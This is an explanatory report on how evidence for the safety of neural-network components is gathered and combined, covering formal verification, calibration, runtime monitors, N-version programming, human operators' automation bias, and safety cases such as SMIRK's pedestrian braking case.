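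The verifiers have faults too. One experienced team's tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. To catch tools that claim false proofs, the competition's organisers include some problems with known answers and others with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. They eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. An assessor would have good reason to ask for the same, since a false proof could lead people to overlook a real weakness.

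Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the installed network rounds at every step, so a result very close to a limit may not hold on the target computer. The competition's new problem format can describe properties that involve several networks, so engineers could use it to check whether the outputs of a network with rounded weights always stay close enough to those of the original.

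### What a proof leaves open

Most proofs about image networks show that an output is stable under small changes to one picture, but not that it is correct. If a detector misses a person in a dark coat, a verifier may prove that it also misses them in every picture whose pixels each differ from the original by at most 1/255. If the detector finds the person, the proof no longer covers the scene after half a step of movement, which changes many pixels by far more than 1/255.

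A more useful property would be that the detector finds every pedestrian within 40 metres. Proving it would require a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which nobody can write. ACAS Xu does not have this difficulty because its inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, so "straight ahead and approaching" is easy to define. The competition included a simplified object detector, but the property to be proved was only that at least one box still identifies the same object when the picture changes slightly.

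Researchers studying aircraft that taxi on a runway have partly avoided the need to define a runway in pixels. They train a second network to generate camera pictures from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and join it to the network that steers. A verifier can then prove a property for every position in a range. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so if it can't produce a puddle across the centre line, the proof does not apply to a runway with one.

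Formal verification is strongest where engineers could have written a good specification anyway, such as for a network that replaces a known calculation. For perception, it can prove that imperceptible noise will not change an output, but it does not reduce uncertainty about the error rate on new people.

### Can the network report its own doubt?

Training does not ensure that a detection score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance that the box contains a person. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about nine in ten of the boxes that score 0.9 are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the scores of one 110-layer image classifier differed from its accuracy by an average of 16.5 percentage points. Dividing the network's raw outputs by a single constant, fitted to separate data, reduced the difference to about 1 point. This correction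 takes little computation, but it can fail when conditions differ from those in the data used to fit it.

Conformal prediction gives a firmer guarantee. Suppose testers measure the detector's error in locating each of 999 people and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the 950th error is 12 pixels, they draw a 12-pixel margin around every position the detector later predicts. For a new person from the same conditions, the true position has at least a 95 per cent chance of lying within the margin, regardless of how the network works internally. Two tools in the 2026 competition use this method on networks too large for exact proofs.

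However, the 95 per cent is an average over all conditions. If one encounter in a hundred is at night, a margin can be wide enough for 96 per cent of people by day but only 20 per cent by night and still meet the guarantee. Developers can calibrate day and night separately, but they have to know in advance which conditions to separate.

### Recognising unfamiliar pictures

A score that is well calibrated for familiar pictures may mean little for a picture unlike any in training. Developers therefore add a filter that tries to reject unfamiliar inputs. (Its use as a live safeguard is a question of system design.) Paul and colleagues describe a runway system with such a filter in front of each network. They list two dangers: the network may receive a distorted picture and give a wrong position, or the filter may reject the picture and leave the aircraft with no position.

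A filter can use a model to estimate how probable each picture is and reject the improbable ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly. Models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than the animals and vehicles.

Even a filter with good test results may be hard to use. Suppose it rejects 95 per cent of unfamiliar pictures and only 5 per cent of familiar ones, and that one picture in a thousand is unfamiliar. About 98 per cent of its rejections will be mistakes, and at thirty pictures a second it will wrongly reject one or two every second. The 95 per cent figure is also questionable evidence, because testers can measure it only on the unfamiliar pictures they thought of. For example, a filter that rejects pictures of snow, fog and cats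 may still accept a picture of a person carrying a mattress.

A familiar-looking picture does not guarantee a correct output either. Paul and colleagues accept that it is always possible for a network to receive a normal input that was absent from its training and get it wrong. Without other information, they add, such an error is usually impossible to detect when it happens.

### Explanations as evidence

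An explanation method for images typically produces a map of the pixels that most influenced an output. For the classifier that told bears from dogs by the snow in the background, such a map might have highlighted the snow, and developers could then have confirmed the fault by testing the classifier on images of bears on grass. Explanations can therefore help developers find defects that are not apparent from an accuracy figure.

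A sensible-looking saliency map is weak evidence that the network is sound. For *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. Some methods still produced similar maps after much of the network had been randomised, so those maps depended more on the picture than on anything the network had learned. A reviewer who saw a map neatly outlining a pedestrian might therefore have approved it even if much of the network was random.

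Agogino and colleagues see more promise in models whose reasoning people can inspect directly. A reviewer can read each rule in a decision tree. A nearest-neighbour model bases its output on the most similar training examples, which a reviewer can examine and object to. Such models usually work only on simpler tasks, but developers can combine them with a neural network that turns an image into a short list of numbers for the simpler model to compare. The reviewer can then inspect the comparison, but not how the network produced the numbers. Another technique searches a trained network for rules of the form "if these neurons are active, the output is a pedestrian", which a verifier can check for a whole region of inputs. Someone still has to show that those neurons correspond to anything an engineer would recognise.

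Durand and colleagues reject explanations as part of the case for certification. They argue that network designs change too quickly and that restricting developers to interpretable models would reduce performance and, with it, safety. They would rather measure the finished model's performance on separate test data, as engineers do with hardware. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who wants an explanation for its own sake, but it is less convincing for a component like the bear classifier, whose test data may contain the same snow as its training data.

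### Which methods can support certification?

In NASA's review, Agogino and colleagues treat all these kinds of evidence as relevant but none as sufficient. They conclude that developers can establish generalisation only by experiment, because nobody can sample every possible input. They recommend formal methods for checking robustness but warn that the size and complexity of networks limit the use of these methods. For a whole system, they suggest replacing the network with a table of its measured error rates and verifying the rest of the system around that table. The result is reliable only if the error rates were measured under conditions that represent those in service.

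The review also says that sample-based testing may be sufficient where a failure would have minor consequences. An applicant could use the review to plan what evidence to collect, but it does not specify how much each assurance level requires.

The FAA's *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published in June 2026 from work that ended in September 2024, found that engineers need better ways to manage the uncertainty in learned models. It recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, and more research, particularly on real-time monitoring and on how people work with these systems. *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, a 2026 keynote at the European electronics design conference DATE, was more hopeful about proof and predicted that formal methods will play a large role in meeting the objectives of the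 new aviation standard.

Paul and colleagues consider the hardest case, a hypothetical level A function, and do not prescribe a particular method for producing the evidence. They conclude that requirements on the network alone cannot control its errors on normal inputs that were not in its training data, so a later component may have to detect them. In their design, three cameras feed three networks, and the flight management system must announce a fault if all three outputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles. That rule does not detect an error when the networks all make the same mistake, as they might at night.

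## Can the surrounding system or a human operator make up for a weak component?

If nobody can rule out mistakes by a learned component, engineers can still try to stop those mistakes from doing harm. They can add a second component that checks the first, a simpler one that takes over from it, or a person who watches the system. An assessor then has to estimate how many dangerous failures each safeguard would stop.

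### Assure the component or guard it

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two perspectives. Under the trustworthiness perspective, engineers seek assurance for the learned component itself through careful training, testing and analysis. Under the dependability perspective, which Bloomfield and Rushby favour, engineers trust the component as little as possible and surround it with guards, which are simpler parts that they can assure by conventional methods. Most practical designs fall between the two and differ in how much their safety arguments rely on the component itself behaving well.

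The case for guarding a network starts from how weak the evidence is that the network itself is safe. Testing cannot demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and nobody understands a large network well enough to argue that it has no dangerous faults. But engineers don't need to understand a network to keep a drone inside its permitted airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect that the drone is near the boundary, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, whatever the network outputs. Like a minimum competency requirement, the boundary is much easier to state than good flying.

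Guarding also has a long history. Engineers have used the same approach to put off-the-shelf software of uncertain origin into critical systems. The guard can also stay the same when developers improve the component. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes this as a goal of ASTM F3269-17, a standard for unmanned aircraft, whose supporters hope that makers will be able to upgrade a guarded function without recertifying the whole vehicle. (Aviation regulators have so far refused to lower a learned component's assurance level because a monitor guards it.)

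One reason to assure the component itself is that a guard can enforce only what it can detect. A simple guard that cannot recognise a pedestrian has to wait until something solid is close and then brake hard, whereas a good detector would recognise the person earlier and let the car slow gently. Guards can also fail or intervene at the wrong moment, and they help only if the system has a safe alternative. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, conclude that engineers can remove the learned component from the safety-critical path only in a fairly small class of systems, those that are mostly conventional with some learning added. For a self-driving car in a city, someone would still have to show that the learned component is good.

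### A monitor, a switch and a backup

The usual guarded design is the Simplex architecture, also known as run-time assurance. It has four parts:

- **The complex component** does the job in normal operation. It can be a neural network.
- **The runtime monitor** checks the component's inputs, its outputs or the state of the whole system against a safety limit.
- **The switch** passes the component's commands on until the monitor reports a problem, and then hands control to the backup.
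- **The backup** does something simple and safe, such as stopping.

Engineers develop the last three parts by conventional methods. The difficulty is deciding when to switch, because the backup needs enough time and space to work.

Take an aircraft that follows the centre line of a runway using a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's position from camera pictures. Suppose the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line, and the backup brakes to a halt. At 10 metres a second, with the brakes slowing it by 2 metres a second every second, the aircraft needs 25 metres to stop. If it is pointing 5 degrees away from the line, it drifts 2.2 metres further sideways while it brakes. It drifts another 0.4 metres in the half second before the brakes respond, and the monitor's own estimate of the position may be wrong by 1 metre. The monitor must therefore order a halt when its estimate reaches

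8 − 2.2 − 0.4 − 1 = 4.4 metres

from the line. A later halt could leave the aircraft off the runway, and an earlier one would interrupt more journeys that were going well. At half the speed, the limit moves out to about 6.2 metres, so slowing down early can avoid an unnecessary stop.

Collins Aerospace built a system of this kind around Boeing's experimental taxiing software. As Cofer describes it, three conventional monitors estimate how far the aircraft is from the painted line. One uses GPS, another ordinary image processing, and the third inertial sensors. A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt. The engineers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, together with proofs that they are correct.

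To test the design, the engineers deliberately used badly trained networks. One had been trained only on morning pictures and had to taxi at 4 p.m., and another had been trained only on afternoon pictures and had to taxi at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This is good evidence that the monitors work against a large and obvious defect. But Cofer gives no failure rates, so the tests don't show how often the monitors would miss a dangerous drift. The monitors are also less independent than they look. The image-processing monitor can correct the GPS position, and the inertial monitor starts from whichever of the other two estimates is better, so a mistake about the painted line could spread to all three.

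Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, studied a check based on neuron activity inside Boeing's network. They looked for patterns of activity that tend to accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. When such a pattern appears, the system discards the picture and takes another, and it stops retrying after a set number of failures in a row. Of 11,108 pictures, 9,125 passed the check.

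| | All pictures | Pictures that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Heading correct (left, straight or right) | 70% | 76% |
| Position correct (one of five zones) | 62% | 66% |

The guard made the network more accurate, but it was a weak filter. It discarded only about a third of the pictures in which the network got the heading wrong (1,143 of 3,333). It also discarded 840 pictures in which the heading was right, though some of those may have had the wrong position.

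The researchers then replaced the camera and network with a table of these measured error rates and calculated the risk of the aircraft leaving the taxiway. The guard reduced this risk, and the chance of giving up was very small. In their model, each new picture has an 82 per cent chance of passing, so ten failures in a row would happen about three times in a hundred million. That figure would be far too low in fog, which would spoil all ten pictures. The researchers state that their analysis assumes the mix of pictures stays the same over time.

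### How much a monitor is worth

Suppose a component fails dangerously once in 1,000 demands, and a monitor catches 99 per cent of those failures. The rate of dangerous failures that get past the monitor is

1/1,000 × (1 − 0.99) = 1/100,000

If the monitor catches only 90 per cent of failures instead of 99 per cent, the rate of undetected failures rises tenfold, to one in 10,000.

Testers can easily overestimate how often a monitor catches the component's failures if they measure it on all demands instead of only those where the component fails. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, for example a pedestrian in a dark coat at night, and the component fails on a tenth of the hard demands and none of the easy ones, or once in 1,000 demands overall. A monitor with the same failure rates on hard and easy demands is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but it catches only 90 per cent of the component's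 failures, because those all occur on hard demands. The two fail together once in 10,000 demands, whereas multiplying their overall failure rates would predict once in a million.

Engineers once hoped that separate development would prevent this. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, and the system uses the answer that most versions agree on. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at universities in Virginia and California each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran them all on a million more and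 compared the answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

On average, the programs failed about 700 of the million tests, and six never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

The results for individual programs are more worrying. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 tests. Version 20, from California, failed all of the same 323, although it was right on 99.9 per cent of the tests overall. Comparing the two programs would have revealed version 8's failures only where their wrong answers happened to differ.

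About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer works with limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The researchers did not blame the specification for any of the shared faults, since people who work separately can still find the same things difficult.

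The experiment used students and one small problem, and the researchers warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it strongly, and the researchers responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had claimed only that the method's reliability may be lower than predicted by assuming that versions fail independently, not that the method was worthless. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, point out that Airbus flight controls, which use different programs for the same job, had flown for many years with apparently no critical failure where the designers had used this diversity. Using different versions does tend to make a system more reliable, but nobody can say in advance by how much.

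The question has become practical again because language models write programs cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many implementations of one specification. There is at least as much reason to expect shared mistakes in programs from the same model as in programs from 27 students, and the same applies to two detectors trained on similar pictures. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a crash in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under the wheels of a self-driving taxi, which then dragged them several yards. They doubt that any test set would have included such an event, so a second detector might not have helped.

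### When the backup may have no faults

There is one kind of pair for which multiplication is legitimate. Littlewood and Rushby consider a complex channel A, which will fail sometimes, and a channel B so simple that it may have no dangerous faults at all. Either channel can make the system safe. Let *p*A be the probability that A fails on a demand, and *p*B the probability that B has a fault. Then

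probability that the system fails on a demand ≤ *p*A × *p*B

The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it has a fault. The proof pessimistically assumes that a faulty B fails every time A does. Whether B has a fault does not change from one demand to the next. Once *p*A and *p*B are known, A's failure on a particular demand is therefore no evidence about whether B is faulty, and the two probabilities can be multiplied. The same argument would not work for two complex channels, because a failure of A is evidence that the demand is hard, and B is more likely to fail on a hard demand.

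The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary one has about 100,000 lines of code, and assessors required it to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary one is hard-wired, needs no software and does much less. If assessors think there is one chance in 100 that the secondary system has a design fault, the bound is

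1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

Assessors also have to allow for causes that could make both channels fail, such as a mistaken safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for these and suggest a cautious value of 10⁻⁵. The total is then 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. If the assessors became ten times as confident in the secondary system, the total would fall only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, because most of the remaining risk would come from shared causes.

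A single test failure in channel B disproves the claim that the channel has no faults. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the analysis to a "quasi-perfect" channel.

The result supports the dependability perspective, because channel A can be a learned component that nobody understands, but the quality of that component still matters. For a monitored system, the bound is A's failure rate per hour multiplied by the probability that the monitor has a fault, plus an allowance for shared causes. If a network fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the monitor is faulty, the product is 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is low enough for a major failure condition in an aircraft but a thousand times too high for a catastrophic one. To reach 10⁻⁹ with the same monitor, developers would need a network that fails dangerously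 only once in a million hours.

The monitor must also check the right properties. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the transfer of fuel between tanks, and the one in charge could no longer send commands to the pumps. Another device measured the fuel independently, but the designers had programmed the warning system to ignore it unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that monitors should check properties from the safety argument for the whole aircraft, such as whether the fuel is properly distributed. Checking a component against its own requirements would miss mistakes in those requirements.

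### Monitors that need to see

The drone's monitor can find the boundary with satellite navigation, but no such instrument can locate the pedestrians. A guard on the car's brake controller could correctly repeat the calculation of distance and speed, but if the detector had missed someone, the guard's calculation would also leave that person out, and the guard would not detect the error.

Bloomfield and Rushby compare several designs by where the guard gets its picture of the surroundings. The table applies some of these designs to the car.

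| Design | What the guard relies on | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Learned detector with no guard | Nothing | Not assured |
| Guard that checks the braking decision | The same detector's list of pedestrians | Cannot be assured |
| Same guard, with two different detectors producing one list | Both detectors | Weakly assured |
| Conventional emergency brake | Its own simple sensor, such as radar | Assured, if its crude interventions are acceptable |
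| Two detectors, the guard and the emergency brake | All of these | Assured, with fewer crude interventions |

The emergency brake gives the strongest assurance, but it covers only some of the dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, and a forward-facing brake addresses only a few of those categories. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and ineffective against sideways collisions at junctions.

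The last design in the table borrows from nuclear power stations, which commonly have three layers. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system stops it if that fails. In a car, a learned safety layer could serve as the limitation system. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake, which cannot distinguish a box from a rock, will stop the car abruptly when it gets close. A safety layer that treats every object as an obstacle could change lanes well before that. Developers need only modest evidence for this layer because they rely on it only to support the claim that the emergency brake rarely has to act.

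Designers can also change the task. A driverless shuttle bus that shares the road needs to recognise pedestrians, but one on its own fenced track does not. This removes some of the reason for using a learned component, but that may be acceptable if the result is a system that engineers know how to assure.

### False alarms and missing fallbacks

A monitor that intervenes when nothing is wrong can cause an accident. Suppose the monitor with the 99 per cent catch rate also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the demands that the component handles correctly. In 100,000 demands, the component fails about 100 times. The monitor catches 99 of these failures and misses one, but it also raises about 1,000 false alarms. If one unnecessary emergency stop in 500 causes a rear-end collision, the false alarms cause two collisions, compared with at most one from the missed failure. The car is still far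 safer than it would be without a monitor, but reducing the false alarms would help more than catching more failures.

Littlewood and Rushby describe a false alarm that made a dangerous situation worse. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor was designed to reset a data connection if the reported roll exceeded 40 degrees a second, because its designers considered such a rate physically implausible and therefore a sign that the connection had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor reset the connection, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank for a while. The monitor worked as specified, so testing it against its specification would not have revealed the problem.

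Littlewood and Rushby calculate a monitored system's risk from false alarms separately from its risk from missed failures, because the monitor alone is responsible for false alarms. Unless the consequences of a false alarm are modest, assessors may need great confidence that the monitor has no fault that could cause one. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the probability of such a fault should be about one in a million. This figure can rise to about one in 1,000 if testing shows that even a faulty monitor would raise false alarms very rarely.

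Switching to a backup is also useful only if the backup leaves the system safe. A reactor can shut down and a train can stop, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air. In many aircraft systems, a monitor can only block a wrong output, and another component then has to take over. For the network that suggests cruising altitudes, that component could be the slower conventional algorithm it replaced. Most perception tasks have no conventional alternative of similar quality, which is why engineers chose a network for them.

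### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car ought to have benefited from sensor diversity, since it had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce the investigators' record of how the car classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Sensor |
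|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar |
| 5.2 | Other | Lidar |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Lidar |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Lidar |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Lidar |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Lidar |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Lidar |

The sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her and which sensor it relied on, so it never predicted her path. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a particularly poor way of combining sensors and say that better methods are now in use, although nobody knows how to assure those either. A separate guard that tracked any solid object, without classifying it, might have had time to brake.

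The last safeguard was a human operator in the driving seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and found that a phone had distracted the operator. It also criticised Uber's oversight of its operators. The design relied on someone staying alert while the car did almost all the driving, so replacing that operator would not have solved the problem.

### The operator as a monitor

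An assessor can treat a human operator like any other monitor and ask what share of the component's failures the operator would catch. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, can lower that share.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

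| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If these figures applied in practice, a very experienced reader would correct fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. If a component is wrong once in 1,000 cases, an error would then go uncorrected about once in 1,800 cases with a very experienced reader and about once in 1,250 with an inexperienced one. Under a safety argument that assumed a 99 per cent catch rate, the expected rate would have been once in 100,000. The review cautions against applying the numbers directly to hospitals, partly because the AI was simulated.

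Other experiments found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), correct AI feedback raised the accuracy of people reading X-ray images by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8. Among students, the loss was 9.6 points. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked pathology experts to judge whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25 per cent. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts changed their verdict to match the advice 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer in 38. Time pressure did not make these harmful changes more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. The reported 7 per cent rate of harmful changes is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the advice was right, so the rate among assessments with wrong advice must have been higher.

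People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people did an identification task and then saw an AI recommendation. Members of the public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0 per cent of 1,592 trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9 per cent. In both groups, people rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. An operator who can override a component can therefore add failures as well as remove them, and an assessor has to count both.

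The evidence is less clear for experts doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, experts did tasks from their own field. Many of the studies that found a bias used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the AI's recommendations carefully. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive may explain much of the effect, though the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were also experts working on a familiar task.

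The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work, and people with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, explaining an AI's output to the operator does not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

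### When human oversight earns credit

A safety argument can rely on operators only if they can notice the error, have time to act, and have a safe action available. A pilot who hears a network read out an airport sign can look at the same sign through the window. But automatic emergency braking in a car, as Rueß and Burton point out, has to work faster than a person can react, so the argument can't count on the driver to step in when the detector misses someone.

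Even where operators have enough time, developers should measure how often operators catch errors, under realistic conditions and with errors that the component makes in practice. The rule for failure-free testing applies too. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that operators catch at least 90 per cent of errors, testers need about 30 independent errors, all of them caught. To claim a catch rate of at least 99 per cent with the same confidence, they need about 300. The result may be too favourable if the test errors are more obvious than those in service, or more frequent, because operators who expect mistakes are likely to look harder for them.

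The measured catch rate also applies only to the working arrangement that the testers used. A radiologist who records a judgement before seeing the AI's answer has something to compare it with, while one who sees the answer first may simply agree with it. A hospital that changes the order to save time would therefore have to measure the catch rate again. An operator who sees only the component's output, such as a list of detected pedestrians, cannot tell that someone is missing from it, so the catch rate for that failure is zero.

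## How is the evidence joined into one argument for the whole system?

By this stage, the developers of the pedestrian brake would have test results, data records, proofs and measured catch rates, each about one part of the car, but a regulator has to decide about the whole car. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim concerns safety, and standards such as UL 4600 for self-driving cars require one. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

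### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three main elements of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test report. An argument is the rule that explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, justifies the claim. Context fixes what a claim means, for instance by stating the operating domain, and an assumption is something the case relies on without proving it. Many engineers draw all this as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with rectangles for claims, parallelograms for arguments and circles for evidence.

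For the car, the top claim could be that it does not endanger pedestrians in its operating domain, which is dry city streets in daylight at up to 60 km/h. "Endanger" needs a definition, because no car can avoid someone who steps out two metres ahead of it. The developers might say that the car endangers pedestrians if, per million kilometres, it hits more than a stated number of people whom timely braking would have saved. The argument then splits the top claim into four subclaims.

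| Claim | Support | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The car brakes in time for a person in its path | Claims 1a, 1b and 1c | The three parts work together as planned |
| 1a. The detector reports the person early enough | Tests on people who were not in the training data | The test streets resemble those in service |
| 1b. The controller requests full braking when a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away | Traced requirements, code review and tests | The distances it receives are right |
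| 1c. The brakes slow the car by 8 metres a second every second | Track tests | The tyres are sound |
| 2. The car rarely brakes hard without a reason | False alarms counted on test drives | Drivers behind keep a normal distance |
| 3. The system switches off outside its operating domain | Tests of the light and rain sensors | The driver notices that it is off |
| 4. The system cannot endanger pedestrians in any other way | Hazard analysis | The analysts know how people use these streets |

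Claim 4 is easy to forget, but without it the top claim could be false even if the first three were true. It is also the hardest to support. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a typical, if egregious, failure of this kind, because nobody had dealt with the hazards of a fault in a single sensor that measures the angle of the airflow.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published what they believe is the first complete and open safety case for a learned component in a driver-assistance system. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. The project followed the AMLAS method and produced all 34 required items of documentation, data and test results.

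When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, the software passes the latest camera picture to a neural network that detects pedestrians. If it finds one, a second network rejects the picture if it is too unlike the training data, and a few handwritten rules reject impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks. The operating domain is deliberately limited to a country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

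The hazard analysis found two dangers: missing a pedestrian and braking for something that is not a pedestrian. The developers derived numerical requirements from these dangers. One is 93 per cent accuracy within 80 metres, which they took from the worked example in AMLAS and then checked in a feasibility study and system tests.

The simulator's catalogue had eight human figures. The developers trained the network on three, used two for their own tests and kept three for verification: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Each figure went through the same 616 scenarios. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the network then tested it on 208,884 verification pictures.

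| Requirement | Limit in the results | Network alone | With the filter for unfamiliar pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per picture within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-picture sequences with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

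The network alone produced too many false detections. The filter solved that problem but raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. However, their written requirement allows misses in only 1 per cent of five-picture sequences, while their results use a limit of 3 per cent. With the filter, SMIRK would fail the 1 per cent limit.

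The averages also don't show who was missed. The filter caused 2,762 extra misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were pictures of the construction worker, the only man in the verification data. About a third of the 92,592 pictures at that range should show him, so his miss rate was probably about 8 per cent, above the limit of 7 per cent. This is probably because nobody in the training data wore work clothes, so the filter treated him as unfamiliar. Borg and colleagues separately checked children, whom they considered the most troublesome group, and found a miss rate of only 0.81 per cent.

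Testers then ran the whole system through 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23, including all four with the construction worker. In the other two, the person started only 15 or 20 metres from the moving car. SMIRK never braked for the cubes, cones and other shapes in the remaining scenarios. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample, braking in all 25 would rule out only a rate of failure to brake above about 12 per cent.

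Borg and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their evidence and warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. The simulated countryside was almost empty, with very few objects that the network could mistake for a person. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature. The full system missed the person in 226 of the 1,031 pictures where someone was only partly in the frame. The filter was so unreliable at close range that the developers switched it off within 10 metres. The case also assumes that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct.

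One weak point is that the hazard analysis rated failure to detect a pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can brake. Rueß and Burton rule out relying on the driver in this way for emergency braking.

### Why good parts do not make a good case

Doubts about separate claims add up. The car's case has six claims that rest directly on evidence, and the top claim depends on all six. If assessors are 95 per cent confident in each, the six doubts of 5 per cent could total 30 per cent, leaving 70 per cent confidence in the top claim. To reach 95 per cent in the worst case, they would need more than 99 per cent confidence in each.

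Parts that meet their own requirements can also fail together. Suppose the car is travelling at 60 km/h when someone steps out from behind a van 25 metres ahead, and the software must detect a pedestrian in five pictures in a row before it reports one. Even if the brakes respond instantly, the car needs 17.4 metres to stop. At thirty pictures a second, it travels 2.8 metres during those five pictures and stops after 20.2 metres. If the detector runs on a slower chip at ten pictures a second, the car travels 8.3 metres before braking, needs 25.7 metres to stop, and hits the person at about 12 km/h. The detector found the person in every picture, the controller applied its rule correctly, and the brakes performed as specified. The fault lies in the assumption beside claim 1, which no component test checks.

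Two pieces of evidence can also share a flaw. The same simulator supplied SMIRK's training pictures, verification pictures and system tests. If it draws people with unrealistically sharp outlines, the network could come to depend on those outlines and still pass every test. A second test on the same simulator would add little evidence, just as a second detector trained on similar pictures may miss the same people.

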